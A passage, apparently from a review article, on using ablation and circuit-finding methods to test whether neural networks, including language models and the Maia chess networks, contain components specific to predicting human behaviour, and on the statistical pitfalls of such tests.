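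Good prediction did not guarantee a faithful response, because rewards and choices agree in ordinary records, so training does little to make a network weigh them as the player does. Xie compared the networks with a simple learning model that tracks the value of each option and has no separate habit term. In the restless game, the simple model predicted worse than all three networks, with a loss of 0.556. But its probabilities changed more like the true rule's when the rewards were false, with an error of 0.407, compared with 0.501 for the GRU, 0.539 for LLaMA and 0.592 for the transformer. In the grid game, LLaMA predicted better than the simple model and also responded more faithfully. Neither kind of model is reliably more faithful, so a researcher has to measure faithfulness separately from prediction.

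The effect also depended on how the rewards were removed. In a check on other simulated players, replacing the rewards raised the true rule's loss by 2.060 nats, but setting them all to 50 raised it by only 1.043. Deleting the rewards raised the transformer's loss by 0.257 nats even at a weight of 0, where the players ignored rewards. Deletion shifts later choices to new positions in the sequence, which can disrupt a network's predictions whether or not the deleted information was useful.

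### From inputs to components

Xie removed inputs and left every component intact, so the experiment doesn't show which parts of a network process rewards. It also had a different purpose from the test for human-specific circuitry, which examines how the network makes its predictions. The transformer's small rise in loss correctly showed that the network depended very little on having the right rewards. The error is to conclude that the players also depended very little on rewards. Similarly, the absence of human-specific circuitry in a network would not show that people choose like any other agent.

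Substitution does carry over to component ablation, where it can create the same false dissociation as compensation by later layers. If an artificial agent's past choices predict its next one better than a person's do, ablating a component that tracks rewards for every player could harm only the predictions of people. The transformer's response to deletion also resembles the damage that zero ablation can do by setting an activation to an unrealistic value.

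### Does Centaur rely on choice history?

Xie's experiment followed a dispute about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could predict choices better than specialised cognitive models even without a description of the task. They attributed much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

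In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. When they removed everything except the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. When they instead replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, it still predicted the participants' actual choices better than the cognitive models on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

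The result with the false command is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict which keys participants would press, and the records in the prompt showed them pressing other keys despite the command, so ignoring it was the better prediction. Centaur also performed significantly worse with every changed prompt than with the full one. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said in the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critique did not refute the broader programme but had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

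A broader test came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the prompts of eight of them in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{ablated}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible responses and $L$ is the prediction loss. An $R$ of 1 means that nothing was lost, and an $R$ of 0 means that the model did no better than an even guess.

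| Information left in the prompt | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Choices and a minimal list of possible responses | −0.26 |

Choice history alone was therefore not enough on average, although it was enough in the two sequential tasks where Xie and Zhu had reported it. What participants saw and were told about outcomes mattered far more than the instructions.

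A model that only lacked information could guess evenly and score 0, so a model that scores below 0 must be making confident errors. In two experiments, the models did better when the events of each trial were removed entirely than when placeholders replaced them. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have read the placeholder "some points" as a real value. Some of the measured damage may therefore come from the strange prompts rather than from missing information.

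The findings are compatible because retraining without rewards, as Xie did, measures how much a network could learn from choices alone, while removing information from a trained model measures what that model relies on. A model can still use the rest of the prompt even when the task's choice history is very informative.

The dispute also leaves open whether Centaur has human-specific circuitry. Past choices helped predict Xie's simulated players too, and those were artificial agents, so a component of Centaur that tracked past choices might well be generic agent circuitry.

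### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used simulated evolution to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a person. They removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time, and played 512 trials with each damaged network.

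The results seemed contradictory. Removing the neuron labelled 0 along with all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score. But removing just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than removing any other connection.

Neuron 0 controlled the action "do nothing". One input pushed it towards firing, and the loop held it back. Without the loop, the neuron eventually overpowered the others and the network stopped playing. Removing both the input and the loop prevented this, as did removing the whole neuron. This resembles the Sprague effect in neurology, in which a second brain injury partly reverses the harm from the first.

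Fakhar and Hilgetag proposed removing many combinations of parts and calculating each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result. One puts the parts back into an empty network in a random order and records how much the score changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

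where $n$ is the number of parts, $S$ is the set already in place and $v$ is the network's score.

Suppose the network scores 340 when intact, 140 without the loop, and 340 without the input, whether or not the loop is there. The loop adds nothing if it is added first and 200 if it is added after the input, so its Shapley value is 100. The input's value is $-100$ by the same reasoning. Removing the input alone would suggest that it had no effect, because the score would stay at 340.

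Fifty-one connections have more than two quadrillion possible combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of them. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron. They concluded that removing one part at a time gives biased results, and that double dissociations have the same bias because each lesion is still made alone. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* makes a similar case for removing several genes at once, since removing one often has little visible effect.

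Fakhar and Hilgetag had complete access to the wiring of their "ground-truth model", but nobody had decided beforehand how important each neuron should be. The disagreement between the two methods therefore doesn't prove that the Shapley ranking is correct. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network does make little difference, but a Shapley value also depends on how the neuron behaves in badly damaged networks that would never normally occur.

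In an earlier experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. This test had a clearer standard because the chip's design was known. Some transistors seemed essential to particular games, but the chip's transistors carry out simple operations that aren't specific to any game. Likewise, an ablation that harms only the prediction of people might have removed an ordinary operation that the other predictions in the test happened not to need.

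### Networks with planted circuits

A stricter test uses a network with the answer built in. Tracr converts a short, human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's circuits are known exactly. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that methods that work on these networks may not work on naturally trained ones.

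Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, made more realistic networks by training them to contain a chosen circuit. The researcher writes the intended algorithm as a set of steps and assigns each step to certain components. During training, the procedure patches activations from one input into another, and the network has to give the answer the algorithm would give if the matching step were swapped. A second requirement stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The collection includes a circuit for the name-completion task studied in GPT-2 small.

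*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses these networks to score attribution patching and several other ways of finding circuits. Its score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5.

A method can score highly and still rank the planted components too low for an ablation test to remove them. Suppose a network has 10 planted components among 10,000 and a method scores 0.99. The average planted component still ranks below about 100 irrelevant ones, so an experimenter who ablated only the top 10 might remove none of the planted components. The calibration should therefore also record how many planted components are in the set the experimenter would ablate.

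Planted circuits also provide a single right answer to score against, which natural networks may lack. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of components that preserves most of the network's performance on a task, and notes that more than one set can meet this definition.

The choice of method matters especially for finding a shared core. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching missed part of a circuit in a model of computer code. It missed the components that copied a variable name to the answer, because both prompts in each pair used the same name. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits. Swapping only the agent's identity likewise misses a shared core, because both prompts use it.

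As of December 2026, a search found no published benchmark with planted circuits for predicting people and artificial agents, so an experimenter would have to build them before relying on the test.

### Planting a shared core and a human-only addition

The simplest calibration network would choose between two moves. Suppose its shared core raises the logit of the better move by 2, whether the player is a human or an engine. In half of the positions, the worse move is tempting to people, and in those positions a human-only addition lowers the better move's logit by 3. In games the experimenter generates from this rule, the engine plays the better move 88 percent of the time in every position. People do the same in ordinary positions but play the better move only 27 percent of the time in tempting ones.

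Because the rule is known, so is the damage that each ablation should do:

| Part removed | Rise in loss on people (nats) | Rise in loss on engine (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only addition | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Shared core | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.33 |

A sound method should find both parts and reproduce these figures. Removing one part at a time gives the right answer here because only the core matters for both kinds of player. The figures also satisfy the crossover condition, although no part of the network is used only for engines.

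Shapley values would mislead in this network. The core's value is only 0.01 nats for predicting people and 0.33 for predicting the engine, so the shared core would look specific to engines. Without the addition, the core confidently predicts the better move in tempting positions, where people usually play the other one. This harm almost exactly cancels the core's benefit in the average over orders. Sampling combinations of ablations is still worthwhile, but the experimenter should look at the separate results as well as the average. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) similarly recommends testing directly whether a component's effect stays the same when another part changes. For two components, this means measuring the network with neither removed, with each removed alone, and with both removed.

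One calibration network is not enough, because a method that always reported a human-only addition would pass. The experimenter also needs networks that make the same predictions with different wiring, such as two complete predictors with no shared core, so that any difference in the ablation results must come from the wiring. Some networks should have only a shared core, and others should have a backup copy of the human-only addition, to test whether redundancy hides it. The experimenter can also vary the strength of the addition from 0 to 3, much as Xie varied the reward weight. Any detection of human-specific circuitry at 0 is a false alarm.

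These trials would supply the probabilities that Davies's use of Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose the method gives a positive result for 90 of 100 networks that contain human-specific circuitry and for 15 of 100 that don't. A positive result on a new network would then multiply the odds of human-specific circuitry by 6, provided it resembled the calibration networks.

That condition is the hardest to meet. Ordinary training doesn't confine a circuit to components chosen in advance, and it may use the same neurons to predict human blunders and to calculate good moves. A more realistic calibration could start with a network trained normally on engine games. The experimenter would freeze its weights, add a few new components that are active only in human games, and train those on human moves. The additions would be human-only by construction, while the rest of the network would be as untidy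 as ordinary training leaves it. The experimenter would still have to check that the additions correct the original network's predictions and haven't learned to predict human moves on their own.

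## Ablation across domains of reasoning in language models

In a calibration network, the experimenter decides which parts serve which task. Ordinary training doesn't fix this in advance, so a network might spread every task across all its parts or use separate parts for some tasks. Researchers have tested for such divisions first in vision networks and then in language models. Of the domains tested in language models, social reasoning is the closest to predicting people. None of these studies compares predicting people with predicting artificial agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about human-specific circuitry.

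### Faces and objects in one vision network

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) investigates why the human brain has a separate system for recognising faces. The study used convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the picture). Networks trained on objects recognised faces poorly, and networks trained on faces recognised objects poorly.

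Nancy Kanwisher and her colleagues trained a single network to recognize both faces and objects, then ablated the filters that mattered most to each task. The network had divided into one system for faces and another for objects. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*.

The division was only partial. According to MIT News, the early stages of face recognition used general visual machinery, and the final stages used components dedicated to faces. This looks more like a shared core with task-specific additions than two complete circuits. Other visual categories also separated to varying degrees.

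The result makes human-specific circuitry more plausible, because it shows that training alone can produce specialised parts. It also suggests that such parts are more likely when learning one task is poor preparation for the other, as it was with faces and objects. If a network trained only on chess engines already predicted people fairly well, training would put less pressure on it to develop separate parts for people.

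### Theory-of-mind units that mattered no more than others

The first large attempt to find a theory-of-mind system in language models by ablation failed. Jamaa and colleagues tested 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers set 1 percent of each model's units to zero.

They chose the units with two localizers. The theory-of-mind localizer contrasted 10 stories about a person who holds a false belief with 10 stories about an outdated photograph or similar record. The arithmetic localizer contrasted 100 hard sums, using numbers from 100 to 200, with 100 easy sums, using numbers from 1 to 20. They then tested the language models on math problems and on three sets of questions about false beliefs, each containing 231 to 686 questions.

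Ablating the units that a localizer ranked highest did not lower accuracy significantly more than the control ablations. On all three sets of false-belief questions, ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy more than ablating the theory-of-mind units. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest-ranked units lowered accuracy the most.

The ranking method may explain that last result. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, the lowest-ranked units have the most negative $t$, so they respond more strongly to the control stimuli than to the target stimuli. For the arithmetic localizer, these are the units that respond most to easy sums, and a model could well need them for mathematics. Units with a $t$ near zero would have been less sensitive to the difference between target and control stimuli, although the network might need them for other reasons.

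The failure to find theory-of-mind units may also come from having so few stories. Suppose a unit's average activation is half a standard deviation higher for false-belief stories. With 10 stories of each kind, its expected $t$ is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1/10 + 1/10}} \approx 1.1 .$$

Even if no unit in the model distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1 percent of units would have a $t$ above 2.6 by chance. A unit with a real but moderate preference would usually miss the top 1 percent because units with no preference would score higher by chance. With 100 stories of each kind, that unit's expected $t$ would be 3.5, and only 1 percent of units with no preference would exceed about 2.3 by chance.

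The arithmetic localizer had 100 problems of each kind, so it probably ranked units more reliably than the theory-of-mind localizer. This may partly explain why ablating its units did more damage. Another possible reason is that hard sums pick out components used for any demanding task. The study is therefore good evidence that the theory-of-mind localizer doesn't isolate a theory-of-mind system, but weak evidence that the models have no such system.

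### Larger localizers and a small effect

Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the shortage of stories by having GPT-5 write new items in the style of materials from brain-imaging experiments. They ended up with 1,400 items in 14 conditions. They wanted to know whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68.

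In 20 of these models, they zeroed the units that each of eight localizers picked out and compared the effect with that of zeroing the least responsive units, which served as controls. On average, ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks slightly more than ablating the control units did. It had no clear effect on tests of grammar and simple inference.

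The average hides large differences between localizers. The table gives estimates from the researchers' regression, where a larger positive number means more damage.

| Localizer | Damage to theory-of-mind tasks | Extra damage compared with control units | Damage to general language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all eight | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Beliefs in economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
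| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Irony and deception | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the economic-game and false-belief localizers clearly picked out units that mattered more than the controls. The economic-game localizer had the largest effect, but it was also the only one whose units clearly mattered for general language. The irony and deception localizer did no better than its control, even on pragmatic tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling, and it fits poorly with the idea of a shared system.

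The economic-game localizer uses questions about a player's beliefs and about the same player's money, so it doesn't bear directly on human-specific circuitry, as a contrast between human players and programs would. In one item, Nora proposes how to split 20 euros with Ben, and neither gets anything if he refuses. She means to offer half, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it.

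The belief question also calls for a statement, such as "Nora is trying to cheat him", while the outcome question calls for a sum of money. Since the researchers recorded activations just before the answer, some of the units may prepare the model to produce a statement instead of a number. This could explain why removing them also damaged general language.

The false-belief localizer has better controls. Its target stories involve a false belief or a frustrated desire. Its control stories include a description of a person's raincoat, a soda bottle that shattered in the freezer and a paragraph about how penguins swim. The strict version compares every target condition with every control condition, so a unit that passes can't simply be responding to the mention of a person or to a hidden cause. Ablating these units still did slightly more damage to theory-of-mind tasks than ablating control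 units, with an estimate of 0.14, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.00 to 0.27.

Even this contrast lacks an important control, a non-human agent. A unit that represents the goals of any agent would pass the strict test as easily as one that represents only human minds. The units may also only track who and what is where, without representing goals. In a follow-up on 13 models, most of the localizers picked out units whose removal damaged entity tracking more than theory of mind or pragmatics, while reasoning by analogy suffered less.

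### Four domains and 46 tasks

Han and colleagues reported much stronger specialisation. They ranked neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters by attribution patching. For each of 46 tasks, they selected the top 0.1 percent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. On average, the sets for two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 percent of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains.

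The researchers ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on every other task, for a total of 2,070 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Drop on its other tasks when its own neurons are ablated (points) | Drop on other domains when its neurons are ablated (points) | Drop on its tasks when other domains' neurons are ablated (points) |
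|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and therefore accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to 19.1. The average for social reasoning is only 7.9.

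Social reasoning is also the only domain where the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled which tasks belonged to which domain, a difference as large as the one between 7.9 and 2.0 appeared 7.4 percent of the time, and one as large as that between 7.9 and 3.7 appeared 14.6 percent of the time. The overlap between social tasks was significant, at 8.6 percent compared with 3.0 percent when a social task was paired with a task from another domain. So there is some evidence that social reasoning has its own neurons, but the ablations alone don't establish it.

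The choice of tasks may explain part of the gap between domains. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and many of these are the same problem written in symbols and in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Tasks this similar should share neurons in almost any network. The social tasks are more varied, covering emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and moral judgement. The weaker effect for social tasks might only mean that "social reasoning" is a looser category. But similarity between tasks can't explain everything, because arithmetic and computer code also shared more neurons with each other than either did with physical reasoning.

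### How well the controls work

The two domains of most interest here, social and physical reasoning, are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary, because social prompts contain words about feelings and relationships and physical prompts contain words about materials and objects. Han and colleagues therefore tested whether two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their wording would predict. Across all 1,035 pairs of tasks, they regressed neuron overlap on how similar the prompts were and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain.

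Belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap, whichever of four similarity measures the regression used. The coefficient was 0.38 when the measure counted shared words, but only 0.14 when it compared the meaning of whole sentences, so similar meaning accounts for a good part of the pattern. Two tasks that require reasoning about emotions will also have similar meanings, so this isn't necessarily an error, but the regression can't separate a task's topic from the reasoning it requires.

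Many of the prompts for physical tasks also mention people, such as Ravi dropping a rubber duck into the bath. A component that responds to any mention of a person would be active in both domains, so it would not explain the differences between them well.

Format is harder to rule out as a cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks give the model two solved examples before the question. Neurons that respond to the pattern of solved examples could raise the overlap among physical tasks and between physical and social ones. Physical reasoning did have the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7 percent. A fairer comparison would use the same format for every task.

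The researchers also applied their method to GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that could do the language tasks but not the others. If the prompts alone produced the four groups, the same groups should appear in GPT-2. Tasks from the same domain did share more neurons in GPT-2, by a factor of 2.7, but this was mostly due to the language tasks. Without them, the factor fell to 1.6 and the effect was barely detectable.

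This control is weaker than it looks because GPT-2 rarely got both prompts in a pair right. It did so for only 3 percent of pairs in formal reasoning, 5 percent in physical reasoning and 9 percent in social reasoning, well below chance, because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions. GPT-2 may represent the difference between "won" and "lost" without using it to choose an answer. Attribution patching would find little structure in GPT-2 either way, because it gives high scores only to neurons that affect the answer.

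The comparison shows that the domains don't emerge automatically from the prompts and the method, but not that a capable model groups tasks by type of reasoning rather than by topic. A better baseline would be a model that matches the large models in size and knowledge of words, such as an earlier training checkpoint of one of them that still failed the reasoning tasks.

The 32.0-point drop on formal reasoning and the 7.9-point drop on social reasoning are hard to compare because the researchers reported damage as lost accuracy and did not match individual items on the model's confidence.

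The comparison within social reasoning is safer because the tasks are the same and only the ablated neurons differ. Social tasks lost 7.9 points from ablating social neurons and 3.7 from ablating neurons from other domains. Tasks in the other domains lost at least 16 points from ablating their own neurons and about 2 from ablating social ones. The averages therefore form a crossover, which different levels of confidence alone can't create, but the crossover isn't convincing because of the uncertainty about the social tasks.

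### Circuits that can do each other's tasks

Shared neurons are only one measure of whether two tasks use the same mechanisms. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) examined whether the skills for producing correct sentences, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, are separate from the skills for using language to reason and recall facts. They compared two measures and got different answers. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and left out social reasoning because language models were generally poor at it.

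To find the circuit for each task, they ranked the connections between components by a refined form of attribution patching and kept adding the highest-ranked ones until the circuit alone recovered at least 85 percent of the full model's performance. To test a circuit, they replaced the activations everywhere outside it with values from an input that had a different right answer. They then calculated its faithfulness:

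$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}.$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score, $m_C$ is the score with only the circuit intact, and $m_\emptyset$ is the score with every part replaced. Suppose the score is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. If $m = 2.0$, $m_C = 1.55$ and $m_\emptyset = -1.0$, then $F = 2.55/3 = 0.85$.

The models had no unified system for grammar, judging by the connections their circuits shared. Circuits for two grammatical tasks typically shared 15 percent of their combined connections, compared with 11 percent for circuits for a grammatical task and a reasoning or factual task. Even the circuits for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital, shared only 43 percent. Most of the connections common to all tasks ran between the feed-forward layers, which contain a transformer's neurons, and every circuit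 included all of these layers.

Grammatical circuits separated from reasoning and factual circuits when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. Grammatical circuits had a typical faithfulness of 0.11 on other grammatical tasks, and reasoning and factual circuits had 0.14 on one another's tasks. Across the two groups, the figures were only 0.01 and 0.05. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, the grammatical tasks formed their own group. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from neurons or whole components instead of connections. All these scores are low, however, so circuits shared only a little function within each group and almost none across the two.

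The method could help show whether a network has human-specific circuitry. An experimenter would find one circuit for predicting people and another for predicting engines, then test each on the other kind of player. If the network has a shared core and a human-specific addition, the circuit for people should contain both and so predict engines well. The circuit for engines should contain only the core and so miss the blunders that people make. If the network instead has two separate circuits, each would fail on the other kind of player. If it has one shared circuit, that circuit would succeed on both.

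The two circuits would have to be similar in size, because Hanna and colleagues found that larger circuits tended to do other tasks better. Given the result for two nearly identical tasks, the experimenter should also measure, as a benchmark, how much two circuits for different samples of human games have in common before concluding that human and engine circuits share little.

### Why the results disagree

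The three studies that include social reasoning seem to contradict one another, with conclusions ranging from no theory-of-mind system to a modular architecture like the brain's. Model size is a poor explanation, because Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference between larger and smaller models. The studies also differ much more in their methods than in their models. All three included Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and four of the six models that Han and colleagues used were among the 11 language models in the study by Jamaa and colleagues.

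| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Localizer | Localizer | Attribution patching |
| Inputs for choosing social components | 10 stories per condition | 100 items per condition | 204 to 2,000 pairs per task |
| Components | Outputs of whole blocks | Outputs of whole blocks | Neurons inside the layers |
| Share removed | 1% | Up to 1% | 0.1% |
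| New activation | Zero | Zero | Value from the paired input |
| Comparison | Random and lowest-ranked units | Units that barely respond to the contrast | Neurons from other domains |

The type of component ablated may matter most. A transformer block's output contains the running total of what all the layers so far have added, so zeroing one of its numbers removes all their contributions to that number, whatever their purpose. A neuron inside a layer has a narrower role, so removing it is more likely to affect only one kind of task.

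The localizer studies also risk removing a few units that the whole model depends on. Hanna and colleagues warn that some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these activations imprecisely can ruin a model's performance, so zeroing them would damage performance on every task. They think localizers are especially likely to pick such units. The $t$-test offers some protection because it divides the difference in activation by the variation. But a single such unit in the theory-of-mind set or the control set could still swamp a small difference between the effects of removing each set.

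The replacement values explain another part of the disagreement. When Han and colleagues repeated their ablations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with zeros, ablating social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 when they used values from the paired input. On the smallest set of questions that Jamaa and colleagues used, a drop of 1.5 points would be three or four questions, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size even with a better ranking.

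The effect of social ablation is therefore fairly small in all three studies. It is absent in the first, slight on average in the second, and the weakest of the four domain effects in the third. The studies differ more on whether language models have specialised parts in general than on whether they have a separate system for social reasoning. An experiment could settle the remaining difference by taking one of the two models used in all three studies, ranking the same neurons by both methods on the same items, and ablating the set each method selects in the same way.

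### From social reasoning to human-specific circuitry

Even if a better study found a clean double dissociation between social and physical reasoning, it would not show that the model has human-specific circuitry. Social tasks involve an agent with beliefs and goals, while physical tasks involve objects that have neither. A component that infers what any agent wants would be essential for social tasks and useless for physical ones, so generic agent circuitry would produce the same dissociation as human-specific circuitry.

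The nine social tasks that Han and colleagues used also don't require the model to predict a person's next action. One is about what a person believes, one is about what a person wants, and the rest are about emotions, relationships and norms. A model that can identify what someone believes may not be able to use that to predict what they will do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that representations of belief can causally affect a model's answers about other minds, but that their connection to planning actions is brittle.

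A comparison with non-human agents is still missing. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that one ablation made three language models attribute more mind to chatbots, robots and animals, with a much smaller increase for humans, but did not significantly change their scores on theory-of-mind tests. A model's tendency to attribute minds may therefore be separate from its ability to work out what a character thinks. But rating whether a robot has a mind is different from predicting what it will do, so the finding leaves open whether a model would use the same parts to predict the behavior of people and robots.

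Tsvilodub and colleagues ran one set of tests with non-human characters, Triangle-COPA, on all 20 ablated models. The model reads what a triangle or circle did and chooses the more plausible of two motives. The researchers averaged these results with those from tests about people. Separating the two could show whether the units that matter for human characters also matter for shapes.

Equal damage would be evidence of circuitry that isn't limited to characters described as human, but not evidence that this circuitry works for artificial agents. People wrote these stories about shapes, and the right answers are the motives a person would have, so the shapes are human in the behavioural sense.

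The tasks that Han and colleagues built would be easy to adapt. In one, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to say whether Ali believes the candle is in the bakery. An experimenter could replace Ali with a delivery robot that has a camera, choose neurons on the stories about people, and ablate them on both versions. These invented results show how the outcomes would differ:

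| What the ablated neurons do | Drop on stories about people (points) | Drop on stories about robots (points) | Drop on tasks about tracking objects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the beliefs of people only | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Infer the beliefs of any agent | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Keep track of what is where | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third column is necessary because Tsvilodub and colleagues found damage to entity tracking. Without that column, neurons that only track objects would look like generic agent circuitry.

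A drop only on the stories about people would still need a second test, because the neurons might respond to the word "robot" or to human names. The bargaining game could provide one, with the model predicting whether the responder accepts an offer. In half of the stories, the responder would be a program that accepts any offer of at least 3 euros, and in the other half a person with no stated rule. The two would differ in behaviour as well as label, since many people would reject 3 euros out of 20 as unfair. The experimenter could then add a person who follows the program's rule and a program that rejects unfair offers, to test whether the ablation impairs predictions about responders labelled as people or about responders that behave like people.

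## Ablation in networks trained to imitate people

An experimenter who wanted to compare people with programs in the bargaining game would have to invent the program, but chess already has strong ones. The experimenter can give a chess program any position that a person has faced and record both moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) lists three things that make chess good for studying human decisions. Programs play better than any person, so lack of ability doesn't stop them from matching human play. Websites record every decision and the exact position the player faced. The players also range from beginners to world champions, and their ratings measure skill accurately. On Lichess, the website that supplied the games, the average rating was 1525 and about 10 percent of players were above 2000.

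### Predicting the next human move

The 2020 study introduced Maia, a set of nine networks that predict the next move in a human game. They have the same basic design as the network in Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network suggests promising moves, and a search program then explores where they lead. Maia has no search program, because adding even a small one made its predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

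Each Maia network was trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating range, with the ranges running from 1100 to 1900. At the rating where it was most accurate, each network correctly predicted 51 to 53 percent of players' moves. The best version of Leela reached 46 percent and the best version of Stockfish 41 percent.

In 2024, Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as inputs. It was 53 percent accurate, compared with 51 percent for the best of the original networks on the same test. Maia-2 was also more coherent, in that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 percent of positions, compared with 1 percent for the separate networks.

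*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, the most accurate of the Maia series. On 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022, the largest version of Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1 percent of moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2 and 51.6 percent for the original networks. Part of the gain comes from the previous seven positions, which Maia-3 receives along with the current one and Maia-2 does not. Monroe and colleagues found that these raised accuracy substantially. The last few moves are therefore a bigger confound in comparing people with engines than Maia-2's success suggested.

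McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg weakened the chess engine Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could search. The stronger versions predicted people's moves better at almost every rating, including those of weak players. Human mistakes therefore have patterns that a shallower search doesn't reproduce, and a network that predicts people has more to learn than how strong the player is. It could learn these patterns with or without separate parts for them.

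Engines also differ from one another. In positions from human games, the strongest Leela chose the same move as the Maia network for 1900-rated players 63 percent of the time, but the same move as the strongest Stockfish only 47 percent of the time. An experimenter who used Leela as the only artificial agent might find much more shared circuitry than one who used Stockfish.

### Ablating every attention head at 19 ratings

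In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated each of the 128 attention heads in a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters, removing one head's output at a time. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads in each. Litman repeated the test at 19 ratings, from 700 to 2500. The weights stayed fixed, so any difference between ratings came from the rating input alone.

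Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a mixture of two lists of numbers that it learned in training, one for the weakest play and one for the strongest:

$$e_k = \left(1 - \frac{k}{5000}\right)e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}.$$

A rating of 700 is therefore 14 percent "strong" and a rating of 2500 is 50 percent "strong".

The main tests used forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once. Litman collected 500 forks from human games for each of four pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook). All of them attacked the king and the queen together, which usually wins the queen because the opponent has to save the king. For each ablation, Litman recorded how much the fork's logit changed in either direction, then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

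$$C = \frac{\sum_l l\,m_l}{\sum_l m_l}.$$

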